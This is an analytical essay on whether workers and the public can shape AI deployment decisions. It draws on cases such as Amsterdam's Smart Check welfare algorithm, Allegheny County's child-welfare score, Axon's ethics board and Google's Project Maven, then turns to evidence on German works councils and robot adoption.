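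The argument also doesn't address participation as a source of knowledge. Coercion and pervasive effects are reasons to demand legitimacy, but the hospital may want nurses to take part because they know things that managers don't. Himmelreich could reply that participation often makes decisions worse, but whether it does depends on the group and the question. That reply is less convincing for eight experienced nurses discussing alerts than for a public vote on a model's design.

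Lin objects that Himmelreich relies mainly on theories that treat democracy as elections or counting votes. Citizen panels may deal better with injustice. Lin also warns that elected governments can end up serving powerful companies, and that leaving AI to existing institutions would not solve this problem. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

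### Who decides for one hospital?

Supporters of participation can also reply that legislatures and regulators do not decide individual deployments. A parliament can ban a type of AI or require safety tests, but somebody at the hospital will decide whether the ranking tool starts on a surgical ward in March, whether a nurse may ignore it and whether her manager may use it to time her. The law may contain few rules about how to make those decisions.

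This is mostly true, but Oakland is an exception, because its elected council voted on a single contract for a stated number of cameras. Himmelreich's proposal also concerns public administration, where officials make individual decisions every day. If the city owns the hospital, it could require managers to publish their reasons for buying the tool, hold a hearing and answer to elected councillors. This would make the decision more democratic without giving nurses or patients their own committee.

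Such oversight is hard to repeat for every tool. In Oakland, a single contract went through a commission, two committees and a crowded public meeting. A council could not do this for every update to every piece of hospital software. It would have to choose the important cases and leave the rest to the people on the wards.

The reply is stronger for private companies, because voters do not choose the board of a private hospital or of its vendor. Himmelreich could answer that most private decisions, such as a hospital's purchase of new beds, do not need democratic approval. Supporters of participation therefore need to say what makes a particular AI system different, such as its power to monitor staff or decide who waits for treatment.

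German law shows that participation can work alongside democratic institutions. An elected parliament gave works councils joint control over technology that can monitor employees, so the councils have legal authority and parliament does not have to judge each product. This arrangement is a better answer than a company's voluntary forum to the complaint that participants lack a democratic mandate, but it does not make participation cheaper.

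### The manager's objection

A manager may agree that nurses deserve a say and still think that sharing the decision would be irresponsible. Suppose the ranking tool would prevent one death a month. If meetings delayed it by four months, four patients it could have saved would die, without having had a chance to object to the delay.

Some AI products also change faster than a committee can review them. Kaiser's managers, who worried about speed and confidentiality, finished their talks with the unions on AI in the same month that OpenAI replaced the main models in ChatGPT. A committee that had spent the summer learning how the old models behaved would have had to start again.

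Researchers who support participation recognise these problems. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues began with more than 3,000 articles for *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (2024) and identified three obstacles to participation in government decisions about AI: the systems are opaque, keep changing and require a lot of resources. Birhane and colleagues write that everyone involved carries an "epistemic burden", the work of learning enough to ask questions and make decisions. In the clinical projects that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, common barriers included lack of time, limited continuity and uncertainty about AI.

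Participation also competes with other good uses of money. One person at an AI company told Groves and colleagues that making language models more truthful would be a higher priority. Many interviewees said that their colleagues lacked the skills to work with community groups. One suggested that a company might reveal intellectual property by publishing even its methods of participation. Another said that bringing members of the public together to discuss AI models in general had lacked focus and that the company had not found it useful.

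The same interviews suggest that participation is more useful when the questions are about a particular product. People on product teams could ask such questions, and they got clearer feedback as a result. For a busy nurse, "Should this alert interrupt you while you are giving medication?" is a better question than "What do you think of AI?", and she can answer the first without knowing how the model works.

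Some stakeholders can also contribute to technical choices. In several of the projects that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, clinical staff influenced the choice and labelling of data and how the tools displayed their results. The Cambridge board showed that residents can judge a scientific dispute if they have months to study it and good advice. Hospital managers are rarely experts in machine learning either, and they rely on advisers. The nurses' lack of expertise is therefore partly a reason to give them advisers too.

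Speed is a harder problem, but the terms of use don't have to change every time the model does. A rule that managers may not use the rankings to time nurses would still make sense after many updates. Nurses and managers could agree on such rules once, then let managers approve any update that stays within them. If safety required an immediate update, the nurses could review it afterwards.

The example of one death a month also assumes that the tool works. Before the pilot, nobody knows whether it will save patients or distract nurses from their care. The hospital needs time to find out, and it can consult nurses during that time without adding much delay. If the tool has already proved effective elsewhere, the manager's case is much stronger.

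Managers sometimes want more secrecy than confidentiality justifies. Confidentiality is a poor reason to hide the tool's error rates from nurses, who need to know when to distrust the ranking. Still, the manager is right that many minor decisions don't need consultation. For example, holding a workshop before turning on a spelling checker would waste everyone's time.

### Opposite remedies for the same workshop

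These critics could all agree that the two-hour workshop was a poor way to involve nurses, but they would replace it with very different things. Sloane and colleagues want to pay participants and, where the aim is justice, build long-term partnerships with them. Maas and Moreno Inglés go further and want participation to have legal "teeth", including the possibility of refusing a system. They also suggest outside audits and different forms of ownership for AI. Himmelreich would put the effort into making public institutions more democratic. The manager would decide after asking a few nurses to test the screen.

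Answering one critic's objection can strengthen another's. Giving nurses a veto would keep them from appearing to endorse a tool they oppose. It would also create a new source of delay for the manager, and Himmelreich could ask why nurses should be able to block a tool that patients need.

For the same reason, Delgado's figures cannot settle the argument. People who think nurses would make good decisions will see their lack of power as a reason to give them more, while people who expect bad or slow decisions will see it as a reason to stop holding workshops. To choose between these remedies, a hospital would need to know what happened where participants did have power.

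## Does participation change what gets deployed?

Suppose the hospital plans to launch its ranking tool on every ward in March. It holds a workshop with nurses, makes the alerts quieter and launches as planned. The nurses have improved the tool but had little effect on the deployment decision. If the hospital had instead launched on two wards or dropped the tool because of what the nurses said, their participation would have changed what it deployed.

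Organisations change their plans for many reasons besides participation. If a hospital dropped an AI tool after nurses objected to it, but the vendor had doubled its price that same week, nobody could be sure which had ended the project. Good evidence that participation changed a deployment requires a record of the original plan, a dated request from participants, and a later decision that matches the request and has no other obvious cause. The number of meetings held and how satisfied people felt afterwards don't show whether participation changed the decision.

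Few cases meet this standard. Kaiser's task force has published nothing by which to judge it, and Oakland's council bought the cameras its advisers opposed, though on stricter terms. The cases below are better documented.

### Allegheny County's child-welfare score

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be neglected, hotline staff decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016 a computer model has helped them by scoring each report from 1 to 20. It uses county records, such as jail bookings and earlier reports about the family, to estimate how likely a judge is to remove a child from the home within two years. State law sends allegations of abuse or severe neglect straight to investigation, so the score matters for the less serious reports. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use.

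Allegheny County asked for bids in 2014 and hired a team of researchers that autumn. In mid-2015 it chose its child maltreatment hotline as the place to use a model, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). It held three early meetings about the project for "key external stakeholders and funders" and three open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Frequently-Asked Questions*, 2019). Attendees could comment but had no vote.

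In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) studied what official documents record about this process, reading 22 documents about Allegheny and two other American cases. They found that the county's evaluators had recorded a discussion about whether the tool would collect new data on families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. A more basic objection is that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena could not find an official document in which the county considered this objection, even to reject it.

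They conclude that the county had filtered out objections to the premise before participation began. It had already asked for bids for predictive tools, so people could discuss how to build one but had no obvious place to say that it shouldn't exist. They call this a "legibility trap", in which an agency decides in advance what kinds of comment it will record, and the comments that would most limit its power don't fit. Families whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. The outside stakeholders the evaluators interviewed came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court.

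This is good evidence about what the county recorded but weaker evidence about what happened at its meetings. Pandey and Saxena did not interview anyone, and a parent may have objected at an open meeting without anyone writing it down. They quote the county's description of its three early meetings but leave out the three open ones. Still, the county chose what to record, and nobody can tell from its records whether such an objection had any effect.

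The county gives a more favourable account, saying that feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout, and some attendees agreed. Scott Hollander, who ran an organisation that represents children in the welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had been to several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, the county's evaluators reported in 2018 that stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's efforts to be transparent and keep them informed. But stakeholders could have been pleased with how well the county informed them without having changed its plans.

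The county's examples of participants' influence are vague. It dropped an early idea of scoring children at birth, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018) attributes this to discussion and preliminary work, without crediting participants. In a later review, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says its policies on using the score changed over time, partly because of input from frontline staff. It also credits managers and its own data analysis, and doesn't say which changes came from which source.

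The same review discusses a 2022 study in which 35 people, including parents, social workers and lawyers, talked about such tools in seven groups. They wanted affected families to have more say and thought the money would do more good if families received it directly. (The first version of the county's tool had cost about $1.2 million to build and evaluate.) The county replied that their concerns "did not appear justified". It cited research that found the tool had reduced the gap between investigation rates for black and white children in the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

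Pandey and Saxena answer with a different study, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity and that staff reduced it to 9 per cent. Both findings could be true, because the first compares decisions before and after the tool arrived, while the second compares staff with the tool acting alone. If so, some of the credit belongs to staff, who often overruled the tool. In the first full year, supervisors sent only 63 per cent of the reports with a "mandatory" score to investigation. Hotline staff may therefore have changed the tool's effects more by overruling it than anyone did by attending meetings about it.

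The research on racial gaps doesn't show whether participation affected deployment, because a tool can be good for children even if nobody outside the county influenced it. The public record contains no change to the decision to deploy that anyone can trace to the people consulted.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's case is better documented, partly because the city gave journalists its model and test results. Smart Check was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council could give advice without being asked, but could not block anything.

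City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, when development was well under way but more than a year before the pilot. Two more meetings did not persuade the members, and in March 2022 they asked the city to stop. They argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. "Everyone was against it," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

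The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. This was a real, traceable change to the model, though the council had asked for a much larger one. The project's manager later said the council was never going to support Smart Check, because its members had strong feelings about the whole benefits system. That may be true, but the remark also suggests that the city would have continued whatever the council said.

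In May 2022, the first tests showed that the model was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the results, explains that the city had to choose between several definitions of fairness. The city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7 per cent for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent for Dutch people, so the model seemed unfair to foreigners. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6 per cent of the Dutch and 33.3 per cent of the others, which makes it seem unfair to the Dutch. City officials chose the definition, although it determined which applicants would bear more of the model's mistakes.

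The team corrected the first kind of bias by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less. When it tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved it. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, says instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and made fewer false accusations. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

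In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, saying the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Earlier that month an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also recommended ending it. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Dutch politicians had good reason to worry, because the national government had resigned in 2021 after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud.

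The pilot's results therefore best explain why Smart Check ended. The team already knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, and they wanted about another year to try. The Participation Council had predicted the problem, which is a reason to listen to it, but the city had rejected its advice 20 months earlier. If the pilot had found no bias, the city would probably have kept the model despite the same objections. The city writes in its project account that participation played a "crucial role" in development, which is fair if it means the choice of variables.

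The city abolished the council in January 2024, soon after the algorithm ended, citing an evaluation that found the council system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024)). The proposal to abolish it came within weeks of the decision on Smart Check, but nothing in the public record links the two. Amsterdam now has a new advisory council on welfare with up to twelve seats, at least six of which must be held by clients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025)).

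Stopping Smart Check did not end discrimination either. The city went back to having staff choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that staff were more likely to wrongly pick women and Dutch people. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered that process discriminatory too.

### The boards at Google and Axon

In Amsterdam the advisers stayed within their role, and the city overruled them. Members of company boards have sometimes had more effect by leaving.

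Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition, but they had no power to stop a product. One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, and said the council could not work as intended in the current environment.

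The protest succeeded, but it did not change a deployment decision, because the council had not yet considered one. The protest may also have removed a source of criticism inside the company. Supporters of the petition could reply that a council whose members many employees did not trust would have made Google's products seem more credible without protecting the people those products harmed. Nobody can test either claim, since the council never gave any advice.

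Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 with members from universities, civil-liberties groups and police forces. Axon had been researching facial recognition, but in 2019 the board advised against putting it on body cameras because it was not reliable enough. The board published its reasons, and Axon agreed. The company may have agreed partly because the product was not ready and several cities were banning facial recognition, but the board's advice clearly played a part.

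In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board considered a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and voted 8–4 against it. Weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools, which went much further than the trial the board had rejected. The board objected publicly. Within four days Axon had paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members had resigned.

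The timing suggests that publicity achieved what the vote had not. The effects of the resignations are harder to separate from those of the wider criticism, since many people outside the board also thought the idea was dangerous. The members could apply this pressure only once, because resigning ended their access to Axon's later plans. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. The 2019 advice had delayed this use for more than six years, long enough for the technology to improve, but it gave no one the power to refuse it.

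### Google employees and military AI

Google's employees have tried to stop military uses of its AI several times, with very different results. They first succeeded in 2018, although they had no formal authority. Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and most employees learned about it only after work had begun. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned.

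On 1 June 2018 a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would continue other work with the armed forces.

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the clearest example here of people changing a deployment decision. Google had expected the work to grow but stopped after employees asked it to. The employees did not get everything they wanted, because Google finished the existing contract first and did not rule out military work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, so the protest changed which company supplied the AI more than whether the armed forces used it.

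Google employees had leverage beyond their letter because the company could not easily replace thousands of skilled engineers when its competitors were eager to hire them. That leverage did not last. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its executives justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Employees had won the pledge by protesting, but it was still company policy, which Google could change without asking them.

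Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to refuse too. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days. It said the agreement contained similar limits, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after criticism from employees and the public.

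In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. They pointed out that Google could not see how the armed forces used a model on a secret network. Almost immediately, news came of an agreement to let the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly said the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

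The employees in 2026 acted at about the time of the decision, rather than months after work had begun, but they still lost. There were fewer of them than in 2018, and a refusal could now do the company far more harm, since the government had just ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's change of wording is some evidence that protest can still affect the terms of a contract, although the company was also facing criticism from customers.

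### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

A government can consult thousands of people before making a decision and still leave them unsure whether their views affected it. In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, called "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should be allowed to grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent steering board ran it. Over about six weeks, people held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. The government promised to publish a response but kept the power to decide.

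The debate came too early for participants to see the main British research on whether GM crops would harm wildlife. It was held before any company was growing the crops commercially in Britain, which looked like good timing, but the government's scientific review appeared just after the meetings ended, and the results of large field trials followed in October.

Most participants were hostile to GM crops, and more than half of those who filled in questionnaires said the crops should not be grown in Britain under any circumstances. The steering board reported that the public was uneasy about GM and that few people supported growing the crops soon.

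*A Deliberative Future?* (2004), an evaluation of the debate by social scientists led by Tom Horlick-Jones, found that the open meetings had mainly attracted people who already had strong views. In a separate survey of about 1,400 people across Britain, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and many of the rest were undecided or saw arguments on both sides. The debate correctly indicated that the public was uneasy, but exaggerated how many people had firmly made up their minds. The organisers had expected this problem, so they also held discussion groups with 77 people not already involved in the subject. These participants' views hardened as they learned more, but remained less hostile than those in the questionnaires.

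In March 2004 the government announced that it would reject GM beet and oilseed rape and approve one type of GM maize with conditions. The decision closely matched the results of the field trials, which had found that growing the beet and rape was worse for wildlife than growing ordinary varieties, and that growing the maize was better. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic, and no farmer grew a commercial GM crop.

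Opponents of GM crops got the result they wanted, but it is difficult to show that the debate produced it. The government would probably have rejected the beet and rape on the trial results alone, and it approved the maize against the wishes of most participants. Public hostility may have made ministers impose stricter conditions, and it certainly gave Bayer less reason to fight them. Supermarkets had already been removing GM ingredients for several years in response to their customers. Horlick-Jones and his colleagues published their evaluation shortly before the government's decision, so they were better able to judge how the debate was run than how much it finally influenced.

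### Timing, authority and pressure

| Case | When people entered | Formal authority | Outside pressure | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | After the call for bids | Advice | Low at launch | None that anyone can trace |
| Amsterdam | During development | Advice | High after a national scandal | Some variables removed; bias in the pilot ended the project |
| Google's ethics council | It never met | Advice | Staff petition | None; Google closed the council |
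| Axon, 2019 | Before a product existed | Advice | Moderate | Facial recognition delayed for six years |
| Axon, 2022 | Before development | Advice | Resignations and press criticism | Taser drones paused |
| Project Maven | After work had begun | None | Thousands of staff and some resignations | Contract not renewed |
| Google's classified work, 2026 | At about the time of signing | None | Letter from over 600 staff | None known |
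| GM Nation? | Before approval | Advice | High | Unclear |

Timing alone explains little about how much influence people had in these cases, although earlier participation is supposed to give them more. Amsterdam's council objected before the pilot but failed to stop it, and the Maven protesters succeeded despite starting late. How much pressure they could put on the organisation mattered more. Early advice does seem to have helped at Axon in 2019, when the company had no contracts to break and no product to abandon. It probably works best when an organisation has little to give up by following it.

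None of these groups could legally stop a system, so the cases show how organisations behave when participants lack that authority, not whether the authority works. The organisations adopted advice that improved a system they wanted, and usually rejected advice to give the system up until ignoring that advice became embarrassing or expensive. An organisation may be right to reject such advice. If Allegheny's tool does protect children and narrow racial gaps, abandoning it because of objections at a meeting would have been a mistake.

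Pandey and Saxena think that people can limit a public agency only if the power to refuse exists in law before the consultation starts, an independent body oversees the agency, and the agency has to prove its case and have it reviewed every year. They derived these conditions largely from Oakland, but even there, according to a 2021 lawsuit, the police failed to give the privacy commission documents it had requested. They write that a case in which good design alone made an agency accountable for an AI system, without any outside legal authority, would prove them wrong. Amsterdam comes fairly close, since the city removed variables on its council's advice. But the city overruled the council on the main question, so the case supports their argument more than it refutes it.

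Public pressure seems to be the best substitute for legal authority, though not a lasting one. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Organisers in Detroit, another of Pandey and Saxena's cases, looked for something more permanent. The police had signed a facial-recognition contract in 2017 without a public hearing, and residents campaigned against it for years. The city council still voted to extend the contract in September 2020, and a study that ended then would have judged the campaign a complete failure. The next year, however, campaigners won an ordinance that requires a hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. They complained that its exception for emergencies left the police too much freedom.

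### What the famous cases leave out

These few cases are included because they became public. Journalists wrote about Axon because board members resigned. If the members had privately persuaded Smith to drop the drones before he announced them, there would have been no story. Nor would there be one if a hospital manager decided not to sign a contract after a nurse raised a sensible objection. People therefore probably need a public fight to get their way less often than the famous cases suggest.

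Famous cases may also make participation seem more powerful than it is. Thousands of companies have presumably bought AI systems after a brief consultation that changed nothing, and few people would write about that. Nobody knows which error is larger, and adding more famous cases would not help, because they would have become famous for the same reasons.

A better study would begin before the projects' outcomes were known. A large health system or a national government could require managers to log every plan to deploy AI before they consult anyone. Each entry would state what the system was for, where and when it would start, what it would be allowed to do and what would make managers cancel it. Researchers would then randomly select half of the projects to give affected people paid time to take part, access to the documents and a written answer to each request. The other projects would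 follow the normal procedure.

A year after each planned launch, researchers would compare the logged plan with what was running, without knowing which projects had involved participants. Projects would need to be assigned to the two groups at random because managers change many plans even without participation. If managers changed 20 per cent of plans in the normal group and 35 per cent in the group with participants, participation would probably explain the 15-point difference. A standard test would need about 140 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, which is too many for one hospital but not for a large government.

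Researchers could use dated requests to check whether people had asked for the changes beforehand. They should count cancellations separately from small changes in settings. Otherwise, making a tool's alerts quieter would count as much as abandoning it. They should also check again after several years, since a one-year study of Maven would have missed the end of Google's pledge.

Such an experiment would have practical problems. Where the law requires consultation, as in Germany, researchers could not withhold it, but they could compare the legal minimum with stronger consultation. Managers who knew that someone would check their plans might write vague ones. Nurses in the two groups would also talk to each other, so assigning whole hospitals would be safer than assigning single wards, but it would require more projects.

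Amsterdam already has part of such a record. Before the pilot, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model could choose applications for investigation better than staff and would treat most groups more equally. Anyone can now compare these expectations with the pilot's results. The entry does not mention that the Participation Council had asked the city a year earlier to stop, or how the city replied.

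## Does shared control slow AI adoption or improve it?

None of the groups in those cases could legally stop a system. German works councils can, at least until a conciliation board rules. Many German workplaces have no council, so economists can compare them with similar workplaces that do. Most of their evidence so far concerns robots and older digital technology rather than AI.

### Why councils might slow technology or improve it

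Many managers expect works councils to hold technology back. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes set out the reasoning in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2018). After managers decide to invest in a system, they still have to inform the council and persuade it to agree, because connected machines nearly always collect data about the people who use them. This takes time, and the opportunity may pass in the meantime.

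*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) describes a further risk that economists call hold-up. Once an employer has spent €1 million on equipment, it can't easily get the money back, so strong employee representatives can demand a share of the profits. An employer that expects this may invest less.

Shared control could also improve adoption. The nurses at the hospital may know that the ranking tool misreads their notes, but say nothing if they fear that managers will use the information to cut jobs. A council that can bargain over job cuts makes it safer for them to speak. It can also press for training, so that staff are able and willing to use the tool. If the council makes a poor tool more expensive to introduce, managers have a reason to look for a better one.

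Companies may also adopt more technology for reasons other than cooperation. Belloc and colleagues point out that when representatives win higher wages or prevent dismissals, they make people more expensive compared with machines. The employer may then automate faster to need fewer people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what happened to the workers as well as what the company bought.

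### German plants that bought their first robots

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, linked a survey of German plants to official records of their workers' jobs and pay. In the survey, plants reported whether they had a works council and whether they used robots. The study covered plants that first used robots between 2015 and 2018, and its main sample contained 17,721 production workers in 718 plants. The workers were aged 25 to 60 and had spent at least two years at the same plant before it began using robots.

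Simply comparing plants with and without councils would be misleading, because plants with councils and plants that buy robots both tend to be larger and more productive than others. Findeisen and colleagues dealt with this in four steps.

1. They paired each worker in a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker in a plant that never had. The two had the same sex, type of job and industry, and similar pay, experience and plant size. Either both plants had a council or neither did.
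2. They checked that the paired workers' careers had developed in the same way during the four years before the robots arrived, then followed them for three years afterwards.
3. They calculated how much more often workers stayed at plants that adopted robots than at plants that did not. They did this separately for plants with and without councils.
4. They subtracted the result for plants without councils from the result for plants with them.

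The figures in this example are invented, but the differences are close to the real ones.

| Share of workers still at the plant after three years | Plant adopted robots | Plant did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a works council | 91% | 87% | +4 points |
| Without a works council | 88% | 88% | 0 points |

Councils may help keep workers even when no robots arrive, but that would raise both figures in the top row and leave the difference between them unchanged. Robots may also change how many workers stay at any plant that introduces them, and the final subtraction removes that effect. The remaining 4 points are the extra difference associated with having a council when robots arrive.

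In the real data, about 12 per cent of production workers had left their plant after three years, so 4 percentage points is a large effect. Workers at plants with councils were no less likely to have a job, there or elsewhere, after the robots arrived. At plants without councils, workers were about 1 point less likely to have one, and those aged 55 and over were about 3 points less likely. Younger workers who lost their jobs mostly found new ones.

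Councils also seem to have protected some workers' pay. They can't negotiate wages directly, but they can influence which pay grade an employer puts someone in. Workers in routine manual jobs, which robots can most easily take over, earned about 3.5 per cent more than they would have without a council. This was because they avoided the pay cuts that similar workers took elsewhere, not because they got a special rise.

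### Why the effect fades when workers are scarce

The councils' effect on retention appeared only where employers could easily find replacements. Suppose a new robot does the work of two of a plant's ten welders. If many welders nearby are looking for work, the manager can dismiss two and hire again when orders pick up, so the council's objection may save their jobs. If welders are scarce, the manager will want to keep and retrain the two anyway, so the council adds little.

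Findeisen and colleagues tested this by comparing the number of vacancies with the number of job seekers in each plant's region, for the occupations the plant employed. The effect was clearest among the plants with the most job seekers per vacancy. When they split the plants into two equal halves, the effect was weaker but still visible in the half with more job seekers per vacancy.

If AI follows the same pattern, a council at a hospital that struggles to hire nurses will do little to keep nurses in their jobs. It could matter much more to the clerks who book appointments, because the hospital could replace them easily and a chatbot can do part of their work.

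### Better robots or better plants?

Findeisen and colleagues also found that plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots than plants without them, and had about as many robots per worker. But the share of robots that were large, highly productive and had to work behind a safety fence was about 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils.

Value added per worker, a measure of productivity, was about 12 per cent higher in plants with councils than in similar plants without them before the robots arrived, and about 30 per cent higher afterwards. The share of workers who received training was about 5 percentage points higher before adoption, almost 15 points higher around the time the robots arrived, and 7 points higher later. Plants with councils also hired fewer people during the change, although their total employment changed similarly. They seem to have relied more on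 retraining existing staff.

Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils raise the standard a robot has to meet. For example, a manager who considers only wages and the price of the robot will buy one that costs €50,000 a year and saves €60,000 in wages. If the council gets the plant to retrain the displaced workers and keep them on, at a cost of €20,000 a year, that robot loses money, and the manager will buy only one that saves at least €70,000. A council could therefore prevent what economists call "so-so" automation, which eliminates jobs without making the company much more productive.

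This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If councils only ruled out poor robots, plants with councils should have adopted robots less often, but they did not. Managers may have bought better robots instead of none, or councils may have made other purchases easier by reassuring staff, but the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The evidence on plants is also weaker than the evidence on workers. It covers 171 to 266 plants, depending on the question, and Findeisen and colleagues describe it as a pattern rather than proof of cause. Plants with councils may simply have had better managers. The margins of error are wide enough that some of the growth in the productivity gap could be due to chance. Even the results on workers may look more certain than they are, because their margins of error are calculated largely as if workers in the same plant were separate cases, when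 one lost order could affect all of them.

More importantly, a finding that councils did not hinder adoption does not rule out that they delayed it. A plant whose council held up a robot from January to July 2017 would still count as having adopted one by 2018.

### Lower scores for digital equipment

Genz and colleagues found some evidence that councils do hold technology back. They used the 2016 round of the same survey, in which managers rated from 1 to 10 how well their workplace was equipped with digital technology compared with others in its sector. The survey's examples of such technology included robots, smart factories, cloud services and big-data analysis.

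Workplaces with councils are better equipped on average, largely because they are bigger. Among otherwise similar workplaces, however, those with a council scored 5.8 on average and those without scored 6.1. The gap remained when Genz and colleagues used another method to make the two groups comparable, and when they included only councils formed before 1996, which employees are less likely to have set up in response to a digital project.

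Managers with councils had not clearly thought less about digital technology than managers without them. Any effect councils have therefore seems to come between considering a technology and installing it, which fits the argument about delay. But the gap is small, at 0.3 on a ten-point scale, and is based on managers' opinions of their own equipment. Genz and colleagues do not claim that councils caused it.

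The gap disappeared where work was physically demanding. In workplaces where no jobs were strenuous, those with councils scored 5.9 and those without scored 6.3. Where every job was strenuous, the scores were 5.7 with a council and 5.6 without. This makes sense, since a council has good reason to welcome a machine that lifts heavy loads. However, the evidence is tentative, because only 46 workplaces were in the group where every job was strenuous and the pattern was no longer statistically significant under the other method.

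### More technology across Europe

Belloc and colleagues found the opposite of Genz's result in a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces across Europe. About a quarter had a union, a works council or other official employee representation. These workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than similar ones without representation, and 3.8 points more likely to use digital data-analysis tools. Overall, about 7 per cent of workplaces used robots and 45 per cent used the data tools.

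Belloc and colleagues then looked for signs that employers were automating to escape expensive or rebellious workers. Neither a history of strikes nor representatives' influence over dismissals explained the link with robots. Much of the link disappeared when they accounted for how far representatives influenced training, working hours and the organisation of work, and how well managers shared information. This supports the more cooperative explanation. The link was also strongest in industries with a lot of unpleasant and physically demanding work, which makes the hint in the German data somewhat more convincing.

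A survey taken at one moment can't show whether representation led to the technology. Belloc and colleagues ran a better test in Italy, where employees gain the right to set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 employees. Firms with 15 and 16 employees are probably much alike in other ways, so a sudden difference at that size is likely to come from the law. They found no clear effect on purchases of robots, but representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by about 6 percentage points. Firms just above the limit also reported more training. The results depended partly on the statistical method. Other employment rules also change around that size, and the researchers tried to allow for this, but it is hard to do perfectly.

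### Do the findings conflict?

| Researchers | Workplaces | What they measured | Difference where employees had representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeisen and colleagues | German plants, 2014–18 | Whether a plant adopted robots | None found |
| Genz and colleagues | German workplaces, 2016 | Managers' scores for digital equipment | 0.3 lower on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Belloc and colleagues | European workplaces, 2019 | Whether a workplace used robots or data tools | 1.4 points higher for robots, 3.8 for data tools |
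| Belloc and colleagues | Italian firms with about 15 employees | Whether a firm bought robots or advanced digital tools | No clear difference for robots, 6 points higher for digital tools |

These results can all be true, because an organization can use a technology without being well equipped with it. Suppose one hospital uses the ranking tool on two wards because its council insisted on a long pilot, and another uses it on all twelve. Both would answer "yes" in the European survey, but the first hospital's manager might score its equipment at 5, while the second hospital's manager might score theirs at 8.

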